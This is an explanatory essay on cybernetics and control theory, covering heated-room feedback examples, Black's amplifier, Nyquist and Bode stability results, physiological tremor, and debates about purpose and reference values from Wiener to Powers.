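# Cybernetics and control theory: feedback, comparators and internal models

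## The parts of a control loop and the origins of cybernetics

Cybernetics is the study of how machines, animals and organisations hold a condition steady or reach a goal by acting, measuring the result, and acting again. It took shape in the 1940s among mathematicians, engineers and physiologists. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in *Cybernetics* (1948), and the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave it a more abstract form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Control theory, a related branch of engineering and mathematics, is older. It studies many of the same devices and supplies most of the exact results about which ones work and how well.

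### A heated room

In a room warmed by an electric heater, the room is the plant, the engineers' word for the thing under control. The temperature the occupant wants, say 20 °C, is the reference value, or set point. A thermometer on the wall is the sensor. The controller, which cyberneticians usually call the regulator, sets the heater's power. Disturbances are outside influences that push the temperature away from 20 °C, such as cold weather, an open window or a crowd of guests. A comparator subtracts the measured value from the reference value to get the error, which is 2 °C when the room is at 18 °C.

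Suppose the room loses 0.1 kilowatts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the street. When the street is at 5 degrees, holding the room at 20 takes 1.5 kilowatts. An open-loop controller does not use the thermometer. Someone calculates the 1.5 kilowatts in advance, and the heater stays at that setting even when the weather changes. If the street falls to 0 degrees, the room cools to 15 degrees, where it again loses 1.5 kilowatts.

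A closed-loop controller uses the measurement. Let this one supply 1.5 kilowatts plus another 0.4 for every degree of error. With the street at 0 the room now settles at 19 degrees, where an error of one degree brings the heater to 1.9 kilowatts and the losses are also 1.9. The controller has no outdoor thermometer; the fall in the room's own temperature is enough. Some error remains, because this particular controller gives extra heat only while there is an error. (An ordinary house thermostat is cruder and just switches the heating on or off.)

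Closing the loop makes a system harder to reason about. Åström and Murray (2006) define feedback as a connection through which two or more dynamical systems (systems whose behaviour changes over time) influence each other. The heater affects the temperature and the temperature affects the heater, so an explanation from cause to effect becomes circular. They conclude that one has to analyse the whole system at once, using formal methods.

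### State, differential equations and transfer functions

The usual formal method is a differential equation, a rule that gives the rate at which something changes from its present value and the influences on it. If 0.2 kilowatt-hours of heat warm the room by one degree, the rule is

0.2 × dT/dt = u − 0.1 × (T − T_out)

where T is the room's temperature, T_out the street's, u the heater's power, and dT/dt the change in T per hour. The right-hand side is heat in minus heat out. At the moment the street drops to 0 degrees under open-loop control, it comes to 1.5 − 2.0, or −0.5 kilowatts, so the room begins to cool at 2.5 degrees an hour. As it cools it loses less, and the fall slows. Two hours later the room is at about 16.8 degrees, on its way to 15.

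The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines how it will behave. Here one number, T, is enough. For a real room, the state would also include the wall temperature, because if two rooms both have air at 20 degrees, the one with colder walls will cool faster. Oppenheim and Verghese (2010), in *State-Space Models*, describe the present state as a summary of everything in the past that still matters. The number of state variables therefore roughly indicates how much a controller or computer program would have to store.

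A transfer function contains some of the same information in a form that suits signals. It gives the ratio of output to input when the input has the form e^(st), an exponential, because differentiating such a signal only multiplies it by s. For small changes around the steady state of this room, with the street's temperature constant, the equation turns into plain algebra and the ratio of temperature change to power change is

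G(s) = 10 / (1 + 2s)

with time in hours. Setting s = 0 gives the long-run effect, 10 degrees per kilowatt. Setting s to an imaginary number gives the response to a steady oscillation. If the heater's power swings by half a kilowatt either side of its usual level once a day, the temperature swings by about 4.4 degrees. If it swings by the same amount once an hour, the temperature moves by only 0.4 degrees. The room smooths out fast changes.

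A transfer function describes only how a system's output depends on its input. Abhilash Patel points out in the course handout *Modeling in State Space, Equilibrium, and Linearization* that two systems with identical input-output behaviour can differ entirely in internal structure. Observing a controller's inputs and outputs may therefore not be enough to establish what is inside it. A transfer function also presupposes a linear system (doubling the input doubles the output) whose properties stay the same over time.

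### Entropy and mutual information

A thermometer is useful to a controller because its reading depends on the temperature. Information theory measures dependence of this kind. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die one of log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result.

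Mutual information is how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If someone rolls a fair die out of sight and truthfully reports an even number, three faces remain possible. The entropy falls from 2.58 bits to 1.58, so the report supplies 1 bit. If a friend reports the toss of a fair coin but is wrong at random one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the report supplies 0.53. Because mutual information measures dependence rather than accuracy, a friend who was always wrong would supply the whole bit, as the listener could reverse every report.

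Suppose the street outside the heated room is equally likely to be at 5 or 0 degrees, and the room has settled. Under open-loop control the heater runs at 1.5 kilowatts either way, so its power carries no information about the weather. Under closed-loop control it runs at 1.5 kilowatts when the street is at 5 degrees and 1.9 when it is at 0, so anyone reading the electricity meter can tell which it is. The heater's power then carries one bit of information about a disturbance that no sensor measures directly.

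Wiener defined the unit of information as a single decision between equally probable alternatives. He said that several people had the idea at about the same time, including the statistician R. A. Fisher and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories. Wiener's sign convention can confuse modern readers because he treated information as a measure of organisation, and so as the negative of entropy. Most later writers follow Shannon and use entropy for the uncertainty that a message can remove.

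### From governors to state space

Engineers built feedback devices long before anyone had a general theory of them. Histories usually start with the centrifugal governor, which James Watt used from the 1780s to keep steam engines at a steady speed. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published "On Governors", which Wiener considered the first significant paper on feedback mechanisms. Åström and Kumar (2014), in *Control*, also credit Maxwell with the theoretical foundation for governors.

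The next advances came from work on ships and telephones. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Control Systems* covers Minorsky's 1922 work on automatic steering, which showed how to determine stability from a ship's differential equations. Harold Black invented the negative-feedback amplifier at Bell Laboratories in 1927, and Harry Nyquist found a simpler test for stability there in 1932. Engineers could measure a system's response to steady oscillations with the loop open and use it to work out whether the system would be stable with the loop closed. In 1934, Hazen introduced the word "servomechanism" for devices that control position.

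The Second World War brought this engineering together with physiology. Aircraft had become so fast that gunners had to aim at where a plane would be, and Wiener worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on predicting its path. A human gunner was usually part of the apparatus and a human pilot flew the target, so Wiener and Bigelow needed a mathematical account of how people steer. They came to think that feedback was an extremely important part of steering. In 1943 they and the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which applied one analysis of purposeful behaviour to both servomechanisms and organisms. The essay *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces this practice of treating machines, animals and people alike to Rosenblueth's thinking.

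Rosenblueth had already presented the ideas in New York in 1942, at a meeting on the nervous system sponsored by the Josiah Macy Foundation. Wiener and John von Neumann then gathered engineers, physiologists and mathematicians at Princeton in the winter of 1943–44. That group became the core of the Macy conferences, which ran from 1946 to 1953 and were chaired by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. The meetings were informal, with about twenty people spending two days together over papers, arguments and meals. McCulloch and the organiser, Frank Fremont-Smith, also brought in psychologists and social scientists, including the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead. Bateson and Mead urged Wiener to work on social problems, but he declined because, he argued, social statistics never run long enough under constant conditions to support the mathematics.

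By Wiener's account, the field had no name until the summer of 1947. He and his colleagues took "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman, which is also the source, through Latin, of "governor". His book *Cybernetics* appeared in 1948. Ashby, director of research at Barnwood House in Gloucester, described his self-adjusting machine, the homeostat, in *Design for a Brain* in 1952 and published *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956.

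Control engineering was meanwhile developing separately. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman published "On the General Theory of Control Systems" and another paper on optimal control. In the following years, state-space methods, which describe a system's state with first-order differential equations, replaced transfer functions for many purposes. An essay about the change is titled *The State–Space Revolution in the Study of Complex Systems*. "Revolution" is a reasonable word here because state-space methods let engineers ask precisely which variables a controller contained and how they evolved.

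### Wiener's programme and Ashby's

The subtitle of Wiener's book, "control and communication in the animal and the machine", reflects his and Bigelow's conclusion that the two problems were inseparable because both center on the message, a sequence of measurable events in time, whether it travels through a wire, a lever or a nerve. Wiener uses a railway signal tower to show that control requires reports back as well as commands. The signalman pulls a lever to move a switch down the line, but the switch may have frozen, or snow may have bent a signal arm. So each switch and signal has a telltale in the tower that shows its actual position, and the signalman must act on that.

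Wiener found the same feedback arrangement in the body. Someone who picks up a pencil does not command particular muscles, and hardly anyone could name them. The hand moves so that the remaining movement shrinks at each stage, which requires the nervous system to receive continuous signals about how much remains. In tabes dorsalis, a late form of syphilis, spinal cord damage cuts off these signals from the legs. The patient has healthy muscles but watches the ground while walking and cannot stand blindfolded. Wiener and Bigelow reasoned that excessive feedback should also do harm, as it does in a steering engine that overshoots further with every correction. They asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshot when they reached for something. He answered at once that this was a well-known condition called purpose tremor, which often follows injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

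A disorder that looks like a badly adjusted servomechanism need not have the same cause as one. Wiener and Rosenblueth went on to study a loop of nerve and muscle in cats. They loaded a thigh muscle until a tap set it contracting rhythmically, measured how single pulses travelled through each part of the loop, and calculated the rhythm by the methods engineers used for oscillating servomechanisms. They got 13.9 contractions a second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 but mostly lay between about 12 and 17. Wiener thought the agreement excellent, but admitted that the work still needed repeating before publication. The wide spread makes the result only modest support, but it is better evidence than a resemblance between symptoms because the calculation started from the parts of the loop.

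Ashby accepted Wiener's definition but built a quite different theory on it. Wiener's cybernetics grew out of particular devices, continuous signals and the statistics of noise. Ashby wanted a theory of "all possible machines", related to real machines as geometry is to real objects. It did not matter what a machine was made of or whether anyone had ever built it, and he took energy for granted. The object of study was always a set of possibilities and whatever narrowed it. Where earlier biologists had asked what supplied the energy for an egg cell to grow into a rabbit, Ashby asked why, of all the forms it might have taken, the cell took a rabbit's rather than a dog's or a fish's.

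His mathematics was correspondingly plain. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* treats change as a series of finite steps, so that counting can answer the important questions and the reader needs no calculus. A machine becomes a transformation, a table that lists each state and the state that follows it, with no mention of causes. In this style a room with a working thermostat might be

cold → mild, mild → mild, hot → mild

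and the same room with its heater jammed on

cold → mild, mild → hot, hot → hot.

The tables show that the first machine brings every starting point to "mild" and the second does not, although they contain no reference to kilowatts or nerves. The first table would describe the regulation of blood sugar equally well.

Such tables leave out detail and could not have yielded a figure like 13.9 a second, but a theorem about them holds for anything they fit. Ashby expected this common language to let students of servomechanisms and students of the cerebellum learn from one another. He cautioned, however, that one science can offer another suggestions but cannot prove anything about its laws. Readers of his later theorem about regulators and models have often been less cautious.

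### The question of the model

Åström and Murray write that a modern controller computes its corrections "based on a model of the system's response to external inputs". They also observe that a good thermostat anticipates a little, switching off before the room reaches the set point because heat arrives late. Such a thermostat may seem to contain a model of the room. It is harder to say whether the closed-loop controller described earlier contains one. That controller has two numbers, 1.5 and 0.4. Someone who knew the room's heat losses chose the first, so one could say that the model was in the designer's head, not in the device. One could also call the heater's power a very small model of the disturbance, since it carries a full bit of information about the weather, or perhaps the heater is just responding to a thermometer. Engineers, biologists and philosophers disagree about whether a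 system that regulates well has to contain a model, and if so, a model of what, and they often use "model" in different senses.

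## Feedback and its limits

### Positive and negative feedback

Circular causation means only that two things affect each other. Two pendulums hung from one slack string drive each other, passing a swing back and forth, but apart from friction the swing neither grows nor dies out. The terms negative and positive feedback describe what a loop does to a deviation. When one variable is given a small, slow push, the feedback is negative if the effects oppose the push after going once around the loop, and positive if they add to it.

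According to *Feedback Control*, a Fresno State teaching handout, a loop is positive when it contains an even number of reversing links, meaning links in which more of one thing leads to less of the next. A warmer sea has less ice, and less ice makes the sea warmer because ice reflects sunlight. Both links reverse, so the loop is positive. In the heated room, a higher temperature means a smaller error, a smaller error means less power, and less power means a lower temperature. Only the first link reverses, so the loop is negative.

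Positive feedback makes a deviation grow without limit only if the loop returns at least as much as it receives. If the loop returns half of any deviation, a push of one unit grows to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to 2.

Rapid oscillations make negative and positive feedback harder to define, because the returning signal can lag by part of a cycle and neither fully oppose the input nor fully add to it. Black (1934), in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, therefore defined feedback as negative at a given frequency if it makes the response smaller than it would be with the loop open, and positive if it makes the response larger. By this definition, the same loop can have negative feedback at some frequencies and positive feedback at others.

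A negative feedback loop need not have a goal. Even under open-loop control, a room that gets warmer loses heat faster and cools again, but nothing compares its temperature with a reference value. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) distinguished two senses in which engineers used "feedback". In the broad sense, some of a machine's output energy returns as input. In the narrow sense, which they adopted, an object's distance from a goal controls its behavior. They described feedback in the broad sense as positive and gave an electrical amplifier as their example, although Black's amplifier used negative feedback.

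### Black's amplifier

A long telephone line needed many amplifiers in a row. Their gain (the factor by which they multiplied a signal) varied with the battery voltage, and small variations added up along the line. When one amplifier carried several conversations at different frequencies, distortion in its vacuum tubes also made the conversations interfere with one another. Black addressed both problems by building an amplifier with far more gain than the line needed and using feedback to remove the excess.

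Let the amplifier multiply whatever it receives by A. A second circuit takes a fraction b of the output y and subtracts it from the incoming signal x. The amplifier then receives x − by, so

y = A(x − by)

and collecting the terms in y gives the closed-loop gain:

y/x = A / (1 + Ab)

If an amplifier has a gain A of 100,000 and the fraction b of its output fed back is 0.01, the loop gain Ab is 1,000 and the closed-loop gain is 100,000/1,001, or about 99.90. If A falls by half, to 50,000, the closed-loop gain falls by only about 0.1 per cent, to 50,000/501, or about 99.80.

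An input of 10 millivolts produces an output of about 999 millivolts. The feedback circuit subtracts 9.99 millivolts from the input, which leaves about 0.01 millivolts for the amplifier to magnify. When A halves, the output starts to fall, so the circuit subtracts less and the remainder grows to about 0.02 millivolts. This doubling offsets the halved amplification and keeps the output nearly unchanged. The circuit therefore compensates for an aging tube without any part that detects or measures the aging.

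When Ab is large, the closed-loop gain is close to 1/b, here 100, and A hardly matters. A small percentage change in A changes the closed-loop gain by a percentage 1 + Ab times smaller. But an error of 1 per cent in b, which the feedback circuit sets, gives an error of about 1 per cent in the result. Black had moved the need for precision from the tubes, which drift, to a passive circuit, which engineers can make accurate and stable. According to the book chapter *Electronic negative feedback*, engineers had already used small amounts of negative feedback to stop amplifiers from oscillating. Black discovered the effect of using a great deal of it.

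Black's measurements agree with the algebra. Raising the tubes' supply from 240 to 260 volts changed the gain by less than 0.01 decibels, compared with about 0.7 decibels for a conventional amplifier of similar size. A change of 0.7 decibels, or about 17 per cent in power, is tolerable in a single amplifier, but in Black's field trial at Morristown, New Jersey, the signal passed through seventy in a row. With seventy conventional amplifiers, the same voltage change would have changed the signal's power by 49 decibels, a factor of about 80,000. Interference from distortion also fell by 40 decibels.

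The same formula applies to the heated room, where the loop gain is 0.4 × 10, or 4. Dividing the 5-degree drop in street temperature by 1 + 4 gives the 1-degree error found earlier. A controller with ten times the gain would leave an error of 5/41, or about 0.12 degrees, and integral action can remove the error altogether.

Feedback does not correct for a faulty sensor. If the thermometer reads one degree too high, the weaker of these controllers holds the room 0.8 degrees too cold, and the stronger one almost a full degree too cold. *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020), a set of lecture slides from Lund University, lists two bad properties of feedback: it feeds measurement noise into the system, and it can cause instability.

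### What the designer still has to know

Black's amplifier contains no description of its tubes, but its builder must at least get the sign of the feedback right. If the feedback circuit adds its signal instead of subtracting it, the output grows until the power supply can give no more. The formula does not show this failure. With b = −0.01, it gives a gain of about −100.1, as if the amplifier worked normally but inverted its signals. The formula is valid only if the signals settle, and here they never do. A thermostat wired by mistake to an air conditioner would fail in the same way, because it would turn on the cooling when the room was cold.

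The designer also needs a rough idea of the gain. The gain can vary a good deal, as Black showed, but a plant that responds much more or much less strongly than expected may need a different controller. Wiener gave the example of a car on an icy road. Drivers who wait to find out how slippery the road is will skid, so experienced drivers give the wheel a series of small, quick turns, too slight to cause a serious skid, and feel how the car responds. Wiener thought a machine could do the same by adding a weak, fast signal to its commands, measuring the response to that signal alone, and adjusting the controller accordingly. He noted that this works only if the plant's response to fast signals is a good guide to its response to slow ones.

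Timing matters as much as sign and gain.

### Delay

Someone adjusting a shower feels water that passed the tap a moment ago. Let x be the number of degrees by which the water reaching the skin is too hot, and let T be the time the water takes to get there. If the bather turns the tap at a rate proportional to the error they feel, then

dx/dt = −k x(t − T)

where k measures how hard they correct. The temperature now is changing in proportion to the error T seconds ago. With no delay, any positive k would bring x smoothly to zero. With a delay, x settles only if kT is below π/2, which is about 1.57.

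If T is 0.5 seconds, k has to stay below 3.14 per second. Suppose the water has been running 4 degrees too hot. At k = 1, the error halves in the first half-second after corrected water starts to arrive, later overshoots by less than 0.2 degrees, and dies away. At k = 4, the water goes from 4 degrees too hot to 6 degrees too cold, then to about 8 degrees too hot, and the swings keep growing.

At the limit, the temperature swings steadily with a period of four times the delay, or 2 seconds, so the bather feels the water as it was a quarter of a cycle earlier. As the water cools through the right temperature, they are still responding to the hottest water and turning the tap towards cold at their fastest. By the time the water feels right, it is as cold as it will get. The bather always turns the tap the correct way for the water they feel, but the wrong way for some of the water still in the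 pipe.

Halving the delay would let the bather correct twice as strongly. Otherwise they must either be patient or predict the temperature of the water still in the pipe, as a controller called the Smith predictor does. If the delay is longer than the whole action, feedback cannot guide it. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave the example of a frog striking at a fly. The strike is so fast that nerve impulses probably have no time to travel from the eye through the nervous system to the muscles and alter it.

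Gradual lags can cause the same problems as a fixed delay. Wiener used the example of a ship steered by a gyrocompass, which he took from an engineering text by MacColl. If the compass error sets the speed at which the rudder turns, the heading responds only after the rudder has moved, the ship has begun to turn and the turn has built up. No amount of feedback from the compass will make that ship hold its course. The usual solution is a second feedback loop around the rudder, which makes the rudder's angle, rather than its speed, follow the compass error.

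### Nyquist's criterion

Telephone engineers called unwanted oscillation "singing". Nyquist pointed out in *Regeneration Theory* (1932) that some negative-feedback loops were stable even though they multiplied a signal by about 100 on each trip round the loop. This contradicted the obvious explanation of singing, that a signal must grow if each trip multiplies it by more than 1. Adding up the trips in this way leaves out how an oscillation builds up from nothing. Using the closed-loop formula doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that a steady state exists, which is what has to be established.

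To apply Nyquist's test, an engineer cuts the loop open, feeds a steady oscillation in at one end, and measures its size relative to the input and its lag at the other. These two measurements give a point on a graph, with the size as its distance from the origin and the lag as its angle. Repeating this for every frequency traces a curve, and adding the curve's mirror image completes it. In the modern convention the critical point is −1, which represents a signal that arrives at full size and exactly half a cycle late. The comparator's subtraction inverts this signal again, so it reinforces itself. (Nyquist counted that inversion as part of the loop and so put the point at +1.) If the open loop is stable, the closed loop is stable when the curve does not go around the critical point, and unstable when it does. If the open loop is unstable, a later version of the rule requires the curve to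 go around the point a specific number of times.

If the lag increases steadily with frequency, it is enough to check each frequency at which the signal returns exactly in step to reinforce itself, and see whether its size is below 1. In the shower, the tap accounts for a quarter of a cycle, since the bather controls its speed rather than its position. The pipe accounts for another quarter when the oscillation has a period of 2 seconds. At that frequency the loop multiplies the signal by k/π, so k has to be less than π, as before. (Nyquist's original proof does not quite cover this case, because a turned tap stays turned, but later versions do.)

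Nyquist described loops that are stable at low gain, unstable at higher gain and stable again at still higher gain. Black had suspected that an amplifier would sing whenever a signal came back in step and at least as large as it started. His experiments suggested that this condition was incomplete, and he took the problem to Nyquist. Black also found that singing usually began at frequencies the telephone line did not use. His amplifier carried signals between 4 and 40 kilohertz, but he had to control its timing far above and below that range.

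According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Nyquist criterion*, an engineer can measure the curve needed for the test when the equations of some parts are unknown. The engineer therefore has to know how the plant responds at each frequency, but not what is inside it. They use that knowledge once, to choose the feedback circuit, and the finished amplifier doesn't have to store any of it in a readable form.

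### Tremor

The 1943 paper compares purpose tremor to an overshooting machine. As the machine steers towards a moving light, it overshoots. The light then turns it back more strongly, and it overshoots further the other way, until it misses the target altogether. A patient with a damaged cerebellum has no obvious trouble at rest, but when the patient lifts a glass of water from the table to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues tentatively suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

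Wiener contrasted this tremor with that of Parkinson's disease, which is most typical at rest and often eases when the patient does something, so that some surgeons with the disease operate quite efficiently. He attributed the Parkinsonian tremor to other feedback loops, which maintain posture. The contrast makes the comparison between patient and machine more precise, but in 1943 the evidence for it was still a resemblance between the two.

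The physiologists Vilis and Hore (1980) later proposed a more specific mechanism. When a displaced limb returns to its place, the opposing muscle has to brake it. They proposed that the cerebellum normally supplies a prediction that lets the motor cortex send the braking command in advance. Without the prediction, the cortex has only delayed signals from the stretched muscle, so its command arrives too late, the limb overshoots, and another swing begins. This explanation keeps the oscillating loop of 1943 but attributes the oscillation to a different fault. Wiener had suggested that the cerebellum proportions the muscles' response to the incoming signals, so damage to it would be like a badly chosen k in the shower example, whereas losing a prediction is more like an increase in T.

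### Bode's sensitivity integral

A stable loop can still make some disturbances worse. Let L be the loop's transfer function, which is Ab with its dependence on frequency included. The sensitivity function is

S = 1 / (1 + L)

and its magnitude at a given frequency is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance there. For slow changes in the heated room it is 1/5. Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories found that, for a large class of loops,

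∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = 0

where ω is frequency in radians per unit of time and the integral runs from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where feedback weakens disturbances and positive where it strengthens them, and the two have to cancel. Halving the effect over one band of frequencies costs a doubling over another band of the same width, or a smaller increase over a wider one. In Black's terms, if such a loop has negative feedback at some frequencies, it has positive feedback at others.

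The theorem requires that the system be linear with unchanging properties, that the loop be stable both open and closed, and that L fall off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. Frazzoli (2011), in *Lecture 16*, covers two exceptions. If the open loop is unstable, with deviations that grow as e^(pt), the integral equals π times the sum of the growth rates p, so strengthening has to outweigh weakening. If L falls off only as 1/ω, the integral is lower, and for a stable open loop it is negative. Chen, in *Principles of feedback design*, notes that the gains of practical mechanical systems are small at high frequencies and usually fall off at least as fast as 1/ω. The theorem does not cover nonlinear controllers, but they are still subject to the limits, stated in bits, on what any regulator can do with the information it has.

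The room can illustrate the rule and an exception. So far its loop has been L = 4/(1 + 2s), which falls off as 1/ω, and this loop weakens disturbances at every frequency. Now give the thermometer a lag of six minutes, or 0.1 hours, so that

L = 4 / ((1 + 2s)(1 + 0.1s))

This falls off as 1/ω². The controller still cuts slow disturbances to a fifth of their size, but it amplifies any that repeat more often than about every 97 minutes. The amplification peaks at 11 per cent, for cycles of around 50 minutes. A controller ten times as strong cuts slow disturbances to 1/41 of their size, but the worst amplification rises to 72 per cent, for cycles of about 24 minutes.

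The cause is again timing. One lag can delay a signal by at most a quarter of a cycle, and a correction that late never makes the error worse. A second lag can bring the delay to almost half a cycle, so heat meant for a cold spell can arrive when the room is already warming up.

In practice, a designer has to fit the amplification into a limited range of frequencies. In theory it could be spread over an infinite range, so thinly that it would be negligible, but Stein (2003), in a lecture first given in 1989, explained that this would require the loop to respond in a very exact way up to very high frequencies. No physical system does that, because structures bend, computers sample at a finite rate, and the plant stops matching its equations. Stein compared a control designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it, and who has only a limited strip of ground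 to pile it on.

Stein's example is balancing a stick on the hand, which is easy with a long stick, harder with a shorter one and impossible with a very short one. An upright stick of length ℓ falls away at a rate p = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so short sticks fall faster. Stein took human control to be good up to about 2 cycles per second. If |S| is level over that range, the integral gives a value of about 2.2 for a stick of one metre and about 4.2 for one of 30 centimetres. Since |S| is 1 divided by the distance from Nyquist's curve to the critical point, the curve for the short stick passes within 0.24 of that point, and a small misjudgement is enough to drop the stick.

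The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, posed much the same problem. At some speeds a deviation in pitch, left alone, would grow at a rate of 6 per second, doubling about every 0.12 seconds. The aircraft's computers and the bending of its fuselage limited useful control to about 40 radians per second. From these figures and the performance required, Stein calculated that |S| had to reach at least 1.75 at some frequency, which was too high for the usual military safety margins. Several design teams looked for an acceptable controller, but none found one. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification. Stein complained that the teams' automated design methods had hidden the problem until late in the project, although a short calculation with Bode's integral would have shown it before design work began.

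Actuators have limited force and speed, which the integral does not account for. Feedback can therefore stabilize an unstable plant only while its deviations stay small enough. In simulations of an X-29 controller, the aircraft responded normally to modest commands, but once the control surfaces were moving at full speed, a very slightly larger command sent it out of control. Saab's JAS 39 fighter, also unstable by design, crashed on landing during an early test flight in February 1989. Stein reported that the official findings were not yet final, but that press accounts cleared the control hardware and blamed how the control laws behaved when the surfaces reached their maximum speed.

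## Comparators, reference values and purpose

### Error and prediction error

A thermostat and a bather adjusting a shower both act on the reference value minus the measured value. Many accounts of perception and movement rely on a different subtraction, between the measured value and a predicted one. Writers call the part that does either subtraction a comparator and its result an error, so evidence for one kind of comparator can easily be mistaken for evidence for the other.

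Suppose the heated room has cooled to 16 degrees, the street is at 5, and the heater runs at a steady 2 kilowatts. The occupant wants 20 degrees, and the room's equation predicts 18 after half an hour. If the thermometer then reads 18, the error is 2 degrees but the prediction error is zero. If it reads 17, the error is 3 degrees and the prediction error is 1 degree. The error is a reason to add heat, while the prediction error is a reason to look for an open window or correct the equation.

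To find a prediction error, a device needs some equivalent of the room's equation and a record of what the heater has done. The Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating a system's state from noisy measurements, works this way. Finding an ordinary error seems to require only a thermometer and the number 20.

### A part or a description

It may not even need the 20. The closed-loop controller described earlier supplies

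u = 1.5 + 0.4 × (20 − T)

kilowatts, which multiplies out to

u = 9.5 − 0.4T

An engineer could implement the shorter formula with a metal strip that bends as it warms and turns the heater down by 0.4 kilowatts per degree. That heater would regulate the room exactly as the original does, but no part would store the number 20 or subtract anything from it. The formula also equals 1.9 + 0.4 × (19 − T), so an observer could just as well say that the reference value was 19. Watt's governor is a real device of this sort, in which the engine's settling speed depends jointly on the weight of the spinning balls, the length of their arms and the linkage to the steam valve.

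With integral action, a heater's power keeps rising whenever the room is below 20 degrees and keeps falling whenever it is above, so the room can come to rest only at 20, whatever the weather. An observer can then infer the reference value from the behaviour, but that value could still be a property of the whole mechanism rather than of a separate part.

The evidence for a separate part is stronger when something can shift the held value without changing the rest of the mechanism, as the dial on a thermostat does. Fever seems to work this way, since a person shivers at a normal 37 degrees when it starts and the body then holds a higher temperature. Even so, the physiologist Andrej Romanovsky argued in 2007 for replacing "set point" with "balance point". Several partly independent responses to heat and cold can settle on one temperature without any single part comparing it with a stored value.

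### Purpose as control by error

In their 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour by the relation between an object's output and its input, ignoring the object's internal workings. They defined behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings, and called it active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. If the remaining distance from the goal controls purposeful behaviour, they called it teleological, an old word for what happens for the sake of an end.

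Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed towards a goal. They admitted that this was vague, but thought the distinction between purposeful and purposeless behaviour worth keeping. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock's designer had a purpose, but its hands move towards no final condition. A gun can be fired at random, so its working doesn't depend on reaching a goal. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because signals from the target steer it.

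This definition removes a traditional objection to teleology, that it explains an event by something that happens later. The difference between the torpedo's heading and the direction of sound from a ship turns the rudder. The sound reaches the torpedo before any collision, so the cause of the turn comes first, and the torpedo may still miss. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* similarly divides the notion of a final cause into two parts and connects the scientifically acceptable part with the negative feedback loop.

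A frog's strike at a fly is a harder case because it is too fast for feedback to guide. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, and the frog does see the fly before it strikes. They therefore called such behaviour purposeful but not teleological. They also distinguished behaviour by whether it extrapolates. An amoeba moves towards the present position of an attractant, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse will be.

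### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked nearly every definition in this scheme, and Philosophy of Science (1950) printed his critique, a reply and his rejoinder in a single issue. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that a still object shows "behaviour" under the 1943 definition if the things around it move. The 1943 paper also never defined "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. In that sense, a clockwork mouse that runs until it hits the wall would qualify as purposeful, since it supplies its own energy and ends in a definite spatial relation to the wall.

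Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly assuming the purposes of the people who built or used it. And people often pursue things that are not there. Someone can search a house for a letter that has already burned, and no signals from the letter can guide the search.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. Their best-known argument, which *The Engineering of Purpose* reprints, is about a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if suitable sensors and controls were steering instead of a person. In either case, the car turns left if the man dodges left, and he would be wise to treat it as having a purpose.

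In his rejoinder, Taylor explained purpose by desire and belief. He used "belief" broadly, so that a man whose chair collapses had believed it would hold him even if he never thought about it. On this account, the purpose belongs to whoever equipped the automatic car, not to the car itself.

The car example is a good answer to someone who thinks the word "purpose" adds nothing when applied to machines, but it does not address the case of the letter that no longer exists. The cyberneticians could have replied that an error requires only a reference value and a sensor reading, neither of which requires the object itself, so the automatic car could chase a shadow. However, that reply refers to signals inside the machine, which the 1943 method excluded.

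### Powers and the control of perception

William Powers, an American researcher who spent decades applying control theory to psychology, argued in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) that psychologists had misread a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics*. They took an arrow marked "input", which enters the comparator, for a sensory stimulus, when it is the reference signal. Engineers draw this signal as coming from outside because a person sets the dial on a machine, but in an organism it comes from within, and sensory input arrives along the feedback path. For Powers, "purpose" was another name for such an internal reference signal.

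William Powers's perceptual control theory holds that organisms control what they sense, not what they do. In a heated room, the thermometer reading stays near 20°C while the heater's power varies with the weather. Likewise, a driver on a windy day keeps the view of the road steady by constantly moving the wheel. An observer who records only the wheel's movements will find them erratic.

Powers tested this with practised subjects who moved a handle to control a cursor, a short bar of light on a screen. Sixty times a second, a computer set the cursor's height to the sum of the handle's position and a random disturbance. The disturbance changed slowly, at no more than about 0.2 cycles per second, and subjects could detect it only through its effect on the cursor. Powers asked them to hold the cursor level with a row of dots for about a minute. They kept it there to within about 2 per cent of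 the screen's full scale, and the handle's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance.

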